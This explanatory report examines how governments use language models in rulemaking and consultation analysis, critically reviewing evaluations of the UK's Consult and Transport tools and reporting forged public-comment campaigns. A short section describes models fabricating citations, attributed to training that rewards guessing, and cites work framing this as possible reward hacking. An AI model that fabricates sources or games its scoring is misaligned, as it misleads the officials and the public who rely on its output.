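# Using AI to speed up legislation, regulatory monitoring and enforcement

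## Why government corrects slowly and what language models could speed up

Governments correct problems largely by reading and writing. Officials read complaints, statistics and research, ask the public for its views, draft a bill or a rule, defend the draft, and afterwards check whether people comply. Many governments now use language models for parts of this work. These are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that produce text in reply to instructions. The hope is that public institutions can then correct problems about as fast as technology creates them, but the tools may also bring errors, decisions nobody can explain, and new opportunities for capture, in which a tool's supplier, its operator or the people who feed it input steer public decisions towards private or partisan interests.

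Officials in Britain use AI tools to sort consultation responses, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses them to summarise evidence. The US Congress and Estonia use them to write and check bills, the US Department of Transportation to draft rules, and Virginia and San Francisco to find old rules to cut. The United Arab Emirates wants to plan the whole process around AI. Other agencies use AI to choose whom to inspect, or have acted on what it flagged in health audits and humanities grants. The public can now also send agencies AI-written comments.

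### The tempo gap

Technology can change society faster than institutions respond. Legal scholars call this tempo gap the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that new technologies are developing at an accelerating pace while the legal machinery that might oversee them is, if anything, slowing down, as legislatures deadlock, regulations become harder to change and courts move very slowly. As a result, some problems remain under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

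*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects chapters on how oversight falls behind technology. One of Marchant's examples is air quality. Congress tied its requirements for meeting the ozone limit to the limit in force at the time, although the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to update that limit periodically. Another example is nanotechnology. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled that some people had insisted in discussions fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern the field. The United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology in 2021.

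Andrew Askland argues in the introduction to the 2011 book that if law waits until a technology nears the market, it may be too late to choose an alternative. Technologies become "locked in" as other systems are built around them, and an alternative that was easy to require early on becomes difficult or impossible. If he is right, a year of delay does more harm at the start than later, which is the best reason to care about speed for its own sake.

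Marchant's 2011 remedies include expedited rulemaking, sunset clauses (expiry dates written into laws), compulsory periodic reviews, specialised courts and rules that state principles instead of details. By 2021 he was recommending "soft law", meaning guidelines and codes that no court directly enforces, though he and a colleague had found that about two-thirds of 634 such programmes for AI had no public mechanism for ensuring that they did what they promised. Nearly all of these remedies change what institutions must do. Language models could instead reduce the labour within existing procedures, and how much this helps depends on how much of the delay comes from that labour.

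### The correction cycle and how long it takes

In the correction cycle, government notices a problem, gathers evidence, consults, drafts, decides, enforces and revises. Federal rulemaking in the United States is a good place to measure how long the cycle takes. Congress passes a statute in general terms, and an agency then writes detailed regulations that have the force of law.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, followed 16 rules from beginning to end. A rule might begin with a new statute, a petition from industry or an agency's own agenda. Staff gather information, sketch the options and seek management's approval to proceed. Officials told GAO that this early work has no set length and is sometimes a major part of the whole process. Economists, lawyers and technical specialists then draft the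 rule and a preamble that gives the reasons for it. The draft goes through internal reviews, and often a White House review, before the agency publishes it for public comment. The agency then repeats much of this sequence for the final version. EPA counted 14 milestones before a proposed rule appeared and another four or five after it.

The 16 rules took just over four years on average from initiation to publication, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The average was just over one year for the four Securities and Exchange Commission rules, just over three for the Department of Transportation's, five and a half for EPA's and seven for FDA's. For most of the rules, the period before the proposal was at least as long as the period between the proposal and the final rule. An AI tool that reads public comments can save time only in the later period.

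These figures are old and come from a small sample. The rules date from 2006 to 2008, GAO warned that they do not represent all rules or all agencies, and the starting dates are the agencies' own best estimates. The consumer group Public Citizen looked at a larger set of "economically significant" rules, roughly those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more. These took 2.4 years on average, rising to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in 2016, according to a summary in the trade magazine Safety+Health, *Public Citizen*. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that such rules took 4.4 years when the agency had first published an advance notice that it was considering a rule, twice as long as when it had not.

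Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that nobody can tell whether the advance notice causes the delay, because agencies may issue one mainly when a rule is already complicated or contentious. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* objects that people who call the process broken rely on anecdotes, such as a worker-safety rule that spent three years under White House review. GAO's random selection and Public Citizen's count partly answer that objection by showing that major rules commonly take years, but they don't show that the time is wasted.

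Revision, the last step, has no natural starting point, whereas even a slow first rule has a sponsor who wants it finished. Askland recalls the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1982 complaint that statutes outlive the conditions they address because nobody revisits them in time.

### Notice and comment

Most federal rules go through notice and comment, a procedure that Congress laid down in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes how it works:

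1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice must name the legal authority for the rule, give its terms or describe the issues, and include a summary.
2. The public sends in comments, usually through a government website.
3. The agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones and changes the rule where it sees reason to.
4. The agency publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. For a "major" rule, broadly one with a yearly effect of $100 million or more, the wait is 60 days.

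People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, judges ask whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. If the agency overlooked a serious objection or cannot explain its choice, the court may strike down the rule and the agency may have to start again, so the quality of the reading in step 3 matters as much as its speed.

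American agencies already have a legal way to issue rules faster without new technology. They may skip advance notice and comments if they find "good cause", meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO found that 128 of the 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025 had no prior notice of proposed rulemaking. There were between two and ten of these in ordinary years, but agencies expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19. They still asked for comments after publication on 99 percent of the 116 "interim final" rules in GAO's set.

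### Delay from work and delay from law

Every step in the cycle mixes labour with waiting, and a language model can shorten only the labour.

| Step | Delay from work | Delay from law or politics |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and gathering evidence | Reading research, collecting data | Waiting for a mandate or for management's attention |
| Consulting | Reading and grouping comments | The comment period itself |
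| Drafting | Writing the text, the reasons and the analyses | Agreement between offices with different aims |
| Deciding | Preparing briefings and answers | Votes, White House review, a change of president |
| Enforcing | Choosing targets, writing up inspections | Waiting periods, hearings, litigation |
| Revising | Searching existing law for what no longer fits | Repeating the procedure to change the old rule |

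White House review is the easiest of the waits to measure. An office within the Office of Management and Budget reviews significant rules from most agencies, generally within a 90-day limit. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a yearly survey from a free-market advocacy group, puts the typical review at roughly two and a half months and counts 449 rules reviewed in 2025. A significant rule is reviewed twice, as a proposal and as a final text, so the two reviews take about five months, or about a tenth of the four-year average in GAO's sample. The reviews also led to changes in 10 of the 12 sampled rules that went to the White House, and in four of those the changes reached the regulatory text. Officials also told GAO that some rules waited in a queue while staff worked on something that management or Congress wanted first.

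Fixed legal periods therefore explain only a modest part of the four years. The rest goes to drafting, analysis, argument and queueing, but nobody knows how much each takes. None of the agencies that GAO visited could produce records of how much staff time individual rules took. One transportation official told the auditors that knowing where the time goes was critically important for redesigning the process. Today's claims that AI saves hours on a task are also hard to judge without knowing the total hours a rule takes.

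### What a language model does, and why it fabricates

A language model is trained by adjusting a very large number of internal values until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. It then writes an answer one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Developers train it further to give useful answers and follow instructions. The resulting model can summarise a long submission or turn a policy instruction into legal prose within seconds. But fluent text can be false, and a model can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a document that does not exist. A false statement or invented source presented as real is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination.

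*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fabricate because training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A developer who tunes a model for high scores therefore ends up with a model that guesses. The paper proposes changing the scoring of the best-known tests so that they stop penalising uncertainty. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), showed statistically that a model that predicts text well should fabricate at some minimum rate even under ideal training conditions. Further training can lower the rate, but the model's probabilities then match reality less well.

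*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of fabrication, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and the reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. The difference matters to an agency because a searchable library of real documents helps with missing facts but does less about a tendency to answer regardless.

Either way, staff have to spend time checking and correcting what the AI produces. But people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. An official who has found forty summaries accurate will probably read the forty-first less carefully, and a fabricated citation looks just like a real one. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, especially where managers expect the tool to save time.

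### Two formulas for the time saved

Supposing the tool works, how much faster does the whole cycle become? If *p* is the share of total time that the faster step used to take, and *s* is how many times faster it now is, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For example, if a rule takes 24 months, including 2 for drafting, and a language model makes drafting ten times faster, drafting falls to 0.2 months and the total to 22.2 months. The overall speed-up is 24 / 22.2, or 1.08. Even instant drafting would only cut the total to 22 months. If the faster work had taken up 12 of the 24 months instead, the same tenfold gain would cut the total to 13.2 months, a speed-up of 1.82. The share *p* matters far more than *s*, and the agencies in GAO's study could not supply *p*.

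The value of *s* needs care too, because it should include the checking:

**net time saved = manual time − (machine time + checking time + repair time)**

In another illustrative case, a document takes ten hours to produce by hand. A model produces it in a few minutes, but an official then spends four hours checking it and two hours correcting it. This saves a little under four hours and makes the step about 1.7 times faster. At that speed, the 24 months in the drafting example become about 23.2. If checking and correction took eleven hours, using the model would take longer than doing the work by hand. An agency can always make the step faster by checking less, but whoever later relies on an error it missed then has to deal with the consequences.

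The first formula assumes that the steps happen in sequence and do not affect each other, but in real offices they can overlap and interact. Staff whom a tool frees from drafting could start on a rule waiting in the queue, which would make the gain larger than the formula predicts. The gain would be smaller than predicted if easily produced text from elsewhere, such as a flood of comments, gave those staff more to read.

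### How widely governments use AI at each step

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reports in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) that 31 of the 36 member countries it surveyed (86 percent) use AI in internal processes and 27 (75 percent) use it in public services. Fewer use it in the correction cycle, with 13 (36 percent) using it to support policymaking and 12 (33 percent) for oversight and accountability. Since the previous survey, the share using AI in policymaking has risen only from 33 to 36 percent, while the share using it in internal processes has risen from 70 to 86 percent. The OECD attributes the difference partly to the higher stakes and more contestable judgements in policy work.

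Those figures cover every kind of AI, including older systems that only score or classify. For generative AI, which includes language models, 20 surveyed countries used it to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and search, 15 to produce automated reports or summaries to inform decisions, and 13 to draft or help draft policy documents. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, so current use is probably higher. The United States and Germany did not take part.

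The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* gives examples from most steps of the cycle. California's legislature used AI to draft a resolution in 2023. Germany's statistical office is developing a system that estimates the cost of complying with a draft law, with people taking over where the cost looks high. A Danish tool searches online shops in 16 European countries for dangerous products. The largest reported time savings come from routine checks. Israeli officials say their country cut the average response time for approvals of well-run charities from 45 days to one hour, with supervisors concentrating on the cases the system flags. The OECD's survey report credits a Brazilian system that screens public purchasing with cutting audit processing from 400 days to 8.

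Both figures describe a single step, and few governments could provide even that much data. Half of the 36 countries surveyed said that evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings informed their decisions to adopt AI, but only 10 reported measuring the impact of any AI use.

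## Sorting consultation responses: the United Kingdom's Consult and Consultation Analysis Tool

Before a British government department changes a policy, it usually publishes its proposals and invites anyone to answer questions about them. Departments run around 600 of these consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Tick-box answers are easy to count, but free-text answers need thematic analysis, which means grouping them by the points they make. Analysts normally read some of the responses and agree on a list of themes, then a trained team reads every response and records which themes it contains. The work takes months and often goes to outside consultants, at a cost of up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

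Two AI tools now do much of this reading. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult. The Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Some US agencies sort public comments in a similar way. Each British team evaluated its own tool and concluded that it roughly matched human analysts, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the team made the comparison.

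### How Consult works

Consult passes the responses through a series of instructions to a language model. DSIT's *Consult*, a public transparency record from May 2025, sets out the steps:

1. **Expanding the question.** The model rewrites each short consultation question with background from the consultation document, so that the question makes sense by itself.
2. **Sorting by stance.** It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
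3. **Generating topics.** It reads the responses in batches, grouped by stance, and lists the topics in each batch.
4. **Merging duplicates.** It combines the lists from all the batches into one much shorter list.
5. **Making topics neutral.** It rewords any topic that already implies approval or disapproval.
6. **Mapping.** It goes back through the responses one at a time, assigns each one any number of topics, including none, and gives a reason for its choice.

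In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for example, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". People on both sides of the argument can mention freedom of choice, so a high count shows only that many people raised it. To find out what they thought about it, officials have to use the stance labels or read the responses.

Before the mapping step, the policy team reviews a long list of proposed themes and can add, edit or remove any of them. After the mapping, officials see the counts on a dashboard, where they can also open the original responses.

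The model in DSIT's record is OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on the government's own Microsoft cloud account. The engineers did not train it further and worked only on its instructions. They first tried BERTopic, an older technique that groups similar texts, but users found its topics hard to understand and could not easily assign one response to several. The team has published the code that generates and maps themes as a free package called ThemeFinder, so outsiders can run the method on their own data. The team did not name a model in its evaluations for the Scottish Government and the Department for Work and Pensions, so GPT-4o may not have produced those results.

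### How the Transport tool differs

CAT follows the same broad plan, using Google's Gemini models. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the tool analyses the same responses several times, each time in a different random order, as if several analysts had read them independently. It then merges the resulting themes. It also identifies "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter for the policy.

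Staff then read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes. In the pilots, this took between one and five hours per 100 responses. To map themes to responses, the tool runs the model several times on each response and keeps only the themes that appear in a majority of runs. The department found that this improved accuracy, particularly in the ranking of themes.

CAT shows a confidence interval around each theme's frequency, calculated by repeatedly resampling the labelled responses. It reflects how the frequency might vary with a different set of respondents. It does not cover the chance that the model has consistently misread a theme, which is probably the bigger worry when the tool has processed every response.

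### How the teams score the tools

Both teams mainly use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that reviewers also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. Suppose the tool assigns 10 themes, reviewers assign 11, and 8 match. Precision is 8/10, or 0.80, and recall is 8/11, or 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

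**F1 = 2 × matches / (tool's labels + reviewers' labels) = 16/21 = 0.76**

The teams calculate a score for each response and average the scores, so a long response with many themes counts no more than a short one.

Two competent people often assign different themes to the same response, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. A more useful benchmark is the score two people get when their choices of theme are compared with each other.

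The Department for Transport also gives a simpler measure, the share of all yes-or-no decisions on which the tool and the reviewer agree, which was 93 to 98 percent. This is higher than the F1 score partly because it counts every theme that both left unticked as agreement. If a list has 20 themes and the tool and the reviewer each pick two, with only one in common, they agree on 18 of the 20 decisions, or 90 percent, but the F1 score is 0.5.

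### What the evaluations tested

Consult's first live trial was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, with over 2,000 responses to six free-text questions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six Scottish officials divided up the responses and corrected the themes Consult had assigned. They changed nothing in 60 percent of responses. In the rest, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult was more likely to miss a theme than to assign one wrongly.

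The Makinson team considered the corrections' effect on the ranking of themes negligible. That seems a little generous, because the corrections swapped the two most common themes on one question, and on four of the six questions at least one theme moved four or five places.

In the much larger Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) trial, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to the 17 questions in a consultation on reforms to health and disability benefits. In the first phase, two people independently checked each of 1,000 answers per question. In the second, one person checked each of another 70,738 answers. The single reviewers left 73 percent of Consult's labels unchanged, while the paired reviewers chose identical labels 65 percent of the time. The rankings were steadier than in Scotland, with only four of 140 common themes moving more than two places. The Incubator for AI also found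 almost equal F1 scores for respondents who reported a disability and those who did not (0.819 and 0.815).

Before the DWP trial, the Independent Water Commission (2025) trialled Consult during its review of the water industry in England and Wales. It used the tool to help identify themes in free-text answers and compared the tool's output with that of human reviewers on a sample.

The Transport team tested CAT in two ways. In "blind" tests, people and CAT analysed the same 9,100 responses separately. In live pilots, staff saw CAT's output and corrected it. The pilots tested the list of themes on 198,000 responses, but the mapping of responses to themes on only 720.

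| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's labels? | Tool against people (F1) | People against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Consult, water review | Not stated in the announcement | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, DWP, main responses | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Consult, DWP, campaign responses, paired reviewers | Yes | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Consult, DWP, campaign responses, single reviewers | Yes | 0.86 | Not tested |
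| CAT, blind tests | No | 0.75 | Tested on some questions with other measures |
| CAT, live pilots | Yes | 0.93 | Tested on some questions with other measures |

In an earlier Consult evaluation, two reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other, so the Scottish result of 0.76 was slightly below human consistency.

### The water review's 83 percent

The UK government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult matched at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, and that the two groups matched each other 55 percent of the time.

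These percentages measure different things, because Consult got credit for matching either group, while each group could only match the other. A tool that copied the first group's labels would score 100 percent on the government's measure, even if those labels were poor.

A fairer measure would be how often Consult matched each group separately. The government's announcement did not include that percentage, but the two it did include give a range for the average, assuming that a match means an identical set of themes. Consult matched at least one group on 83 percent of responses. It can have matched exactly one group only where the two groups differed, which was on 45 percent of responses, so it must have matched both on at least 38 percent (83 minus 45). It cannot have matched both on more than 55 percent, because the groups matched each other on only 55 percent. Its average match with a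 single group is half the sum of 83 and the share on which it matched both, or between about 60 and 69 percent.

Consult therefore still beats the 55 percent, but by 5 to 14 points instead of 28. The F1 scores, which the UK government put in the notes for editors, also show a modest lead and are a better summary of the result than the headline.

### Whether reviewers follow the machine

In the Scottish and DWP trials, reviewers saw Consult's labels before making their own judgement. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring), so some of the agreement may come from reviewers leaving doubtful labels unchanged.

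The DWP design also favours Consult because both reviewers started from its labels. Two people who each make a few changes to the same labels will usually end up closer to the original than to each other, unless they make the same changes. If each reviewer left 73 percent of answers alone and the changes fell at random, both would have left alone only 53 percent (0.73 × 0.73). The real reviewers agreed more often than that, presumably because they tended to correct the same mistakes. But the finding that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other is still weak evidence that it labels as well as a person. The policy experts also gave further feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the 0.82 and the 0.71 may not refer to the same lists of themes.

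The design would still have exposed a very bad tool, because careful reviewers would have repeatedly made the same corrections and agreed with each other far more than with Consult.

The results for responses that came through a campaign website are more troubling. With paired reviewers, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored 0.48 against each other. With single reviewers, its score rose to 0.86. Better themes or reviewers accepting what was on the screen could each explain part of the rise, and the two effects cannot be separated using the published scores. The Incubator for AI called the results "sufficiently encouraging".

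An earlier and much smaller test mostly avoided this problem. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently without help from the tool, and a senior adviser supplied the answers that counted as correct. According to DSIT, Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 percent of the time, against 70 to 73 percent for the two advisers. So people did better than Consult in the test where anchoring was least likely. But the two advisers matched each other only 62 percent of the time. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a newer model might close the gap.

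CAT's scores show a similar pattern. They were 0.75 when people worked separately and 0.93 when people corrected the tool's output. Anchoring can't account for the whole difference, because the two designs used different responses and different kinds of reviewer, including crowdsourced workers for some of the blind tests. To measure anchoring properly, a team would have to give the same responses to two groups of reviewers and show the tool's labels to only one group.

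The Department for Transport acknowledges the risk of anchoring in its live pilots, but argues that the reviewers there knew the policy area. It ran the blind tests partly to avoid the problem. On the questions where the department could make the comparison, CAT generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. The Incubator for AI notes that reviewers spent longer on long answers and on those where they changed the AI's output, which suggests that they were reading. But long answers take longer to read, so the timings do not show that the reviewers made up their own minds.

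Of these scores, CAT's 0.75 in the blind test is probably the best guide to how well a tool maps responses to themes without help. Even that test gave the tool a list of themes people had written. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which a language model had to produce the themes as well as map responses to them, and the best F1 score was 0.45. Responses cannot be mapped to a theme that is missing from the list, so errors in producing the themes carry over into the mapping.

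### What theme counts miss

The list of themes therefore matters more than the mapping. In the blind tests, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified (75 percent), and only half of the themes it proposed matched one of theirs. The unmatched themes may include both real points that the analysts missed and fabrications, but the department did not separate the two.

Consult was also poor at detecting missing themes. In Scotland it used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers' final version had 793 uses. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or recorded a negative tone. The reviewers later felt that Consult's original long list of themes had covered most of the missing points and that they should have cut less of it. In the DWP trial, reviewers marked only 4.5 percent of answers as fitting none of the listed themes.

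A point that one respondent makes can also matter more than one that thousands make, for example if a hospital explains that a proposed rule would stop it from using a piece of equipment. The Incubator for AI excluded themes found in fewer than 5 percent of answers from its DWP ranking test, reasoning that they would not change the overall interpretation. This is sensible if officials want to know the general mood, but not if the consultation is meant to uncover problems that the department has not thought of.

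CAT's golden insights address this directly. Staff kept most of the insights the tool proposed, and these made up 90 percent of the final list in the live pilots. But staff could add a missing insight only if they came across it in the responses they read. If three out of 10,000 responses contain a crucial point, a random sample of 200 has about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. The 90 percent figure is therefore good evidence that staff found the tool's suggestions useful, but much weaker evidence that the tool found nearly all the important insights.

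Technical evidence is another difficulty, because labelling a submission with a theme such as infrastructure doesn't assess whether its engineering is right. The Independent Water Commission had its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups individually, rather than relying on the tool. It also handled two of the campaigns separately because their replies did not follow its questionnaire.

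Most of the "over 50,000 responses" in the government's announcement came through campaigns by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. These campaigns accounted for 48,345 of the 50,114 submissions, and only 1,769 arrived directly. A count of themes in responses like these depends heavily on which groups organised well, and machine-written submissions could distort it further.

The two teams seem to disagree about how much the counts should matter. Makinson and colleagues describe theme rankings as the key driver of policy recommendations. The Department for Transport points out that people choose whether to respond, so the frequency of a theme is weak evidence of public opinion, and a more common theme does not necessarily deserve more influence. In its internal guidance, the department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. The department's position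 is safer because it gives officials a reason to read beyond the most common themes.

Using Consult also raises the legal question of whether officials have properly considered a response that only a machine has read. DSIT acknowledges "legal and process-based concerns" and was working through them with lawyers in 2025. On the day it published this record, the government announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without manually reviewing every response. They would still review the themes and could search the responses, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

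Outsiders can check the sorting only if they can see the submissions. When asked about the water review, the environment minister Emma Hardy said it was for the commission to decide whether to publish the submissions (Hardy, 2025, *Independent Water Commission*).

### Time and money saved

The water review provides the most specific figures. According to the UK government, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. These figures exclude the work of agreeing on the list of themes, reading the long submissions and writing the summary.

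The 22-hour figure depends on checking a sample, because checking all 50,000 responses in that time would allow less than two seconds for each. DWP reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per answer, and at that speed they would check about 4,200 answers in 22 hours.

Checking every label would remove much of the time saved. In DSIT's early test, Consult took three minutes to do work that took a person six hours. If the six hours were for one adviser's 600 responses, the adviser spent 36 seconds on each. Checking one of Consult's labels took a median of 19 seconds in the DWP trial and 23 in Scotland. These are different consultations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that full checking would make the mapping less than twice as fast, compared with 120 times as fast with no checking. The claim that Consult is 400 times cheaper comes from the same early test.

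Theme sign-off also takes staff time. The Scottish officials found it demanding, and it did not get easier with practice. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable in that form for future consultations. The officials were still pleased overall, and one said the tool had "saved us a heck of a lot of time", but the evaluation did not measure how much time it saved.

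Analysing consultation responses takes UK officials an estimated 75,000 days a year, worth £20 million. That is 150 working days for each of the 500 consultations a year that the government assumes. The government's largest claim is that Consult could save all 75,000 days, but officials would then have to spend no time on themes, mapping or checks. The Incubator for AI makes the more cautious claim that Consult could "significantly reduce" the £20 million.

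The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50 to 70 percent of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation, or £1.5 million to £4 million a year if the department used it for all of its roughly 55 consultations. The department says manual analysis of free text typically takes over half of a consultation's budget. If it took 60 percent, the tool would have to remove five-sixths of that work to save even 50 percent overall. This is plausible if staff correct the list of themes but do not check the mapping. The Transport team recommends that staff spend their time reviewing the themes and interpreting the results, and treats a formal review of the mapping as optional.

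It is harder to tell whether any of this makes policy arrive sooner. The government did not estimate when it would have decided to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, without Consult, though it claimed the tool had helped to speed up the decision. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) repeated the claim. The two hours of sorting and 22 hours of checking were a small part of the three months between the call for evidence closing on 23 April 2025 and the commission publishing its summary of responses on 21 July. Consult could still have saved substantial time if sorting by hand would have delayed everything else.

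In May 2025 the technology secretary expected departments to start using Consult very soon, but it has spread more slowly than that. In September 2026 the Incubator for AI was testing it on a small number of live consultations and could not take on new ones, with a wider rollout planned for 2027.

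## Public comments written by machine

Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool sort the responses a department receives, but neither checks whether the person named on a response sent it. Campaigners can now use language models to send a regulator thousands of differently worded letters at very little cost. The main American example is a 2025 campaign against air pollution rules in Southern California. News reports and politicians have described its letters as AI-generated, but the company that sent them denies this. The better evidence against the campaign is that some of the people named on the letters knew nothing about them.

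### The campaign against the gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The fees would have started at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

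The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before its board voted in June 2025. Agency insiders told the newspaper that a typical agenda item gets a handful of comments at most. Public records and district staff confirmed that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns SoCalGas, a gas utility that opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted over half a million people from its database. If every email came from a different person, about 4 percent of those contacted took part. That response rate is plausible, so the number of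 emails alone is not evidence of forgery.

### Whether the named senders had written

Some of the emails looked odd to staff. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address proves little, because a platform that sends letters for willing supporters could produce the same pattern.

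The district then contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised a comment. Only five replied, of whom two said they had and three had no knowledge of the letters. The district rightly said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. Three out of five is 60 percent, but with so few replies the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent. Even that range assumes that the five resemble the 167 who did not reply, and people who discover that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply. At the same response rate, the district would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 answers. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check.

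Clevinger suggested that the three people might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. After the Los Angeles Times published its story, he told the paper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, although clients were using the tool in others. He cited confidentiality agreements and would not explain how CiviClick had produced the letters or found the senders. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. No public evidence settles whether AI wrote the letters.

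Whether a machine wrote a comment may matter less than the press coverage suggests. A resident can ask a chatbot to put a real objection into good English without misleading anyone, but a letter sent in a resident's name without consent misleads the board that receives it, even if a person wrote every word.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

The board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee, with no date for another vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink claimed in a sponsored magazine article that the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), argued that they "seemingly worked".

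None of this shows that any board member changed sides. The insiders were anonymous, Klink was promoting his own campaign, and the opinion article inferred the emails' effect from the result of the vote. The board also faced other pressure. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to write and testify. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, objected to the cost for households. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but nobody has shown that they were.

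California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate an AI "astroturf" campaign, meaning a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

Much smaller campaigns can cause the same trouble. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written emails sent to the local air district in their names through another platform, Speak4. The business group behind the campaign denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the software company sent at least 85 emails. The district's staff noted the local opposition and recommended delaying a water-heater rule by a year. Green,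 writing for the climate news site DeSmog, also found that the oil company Chevron gave the business group about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, after the Chronicle had exposed the forged emails. Neither Chevron nor the group has said what the money was for.

Fake comments can also support a project. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent submissions in favour of a data centre's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

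### Fake comments before language models

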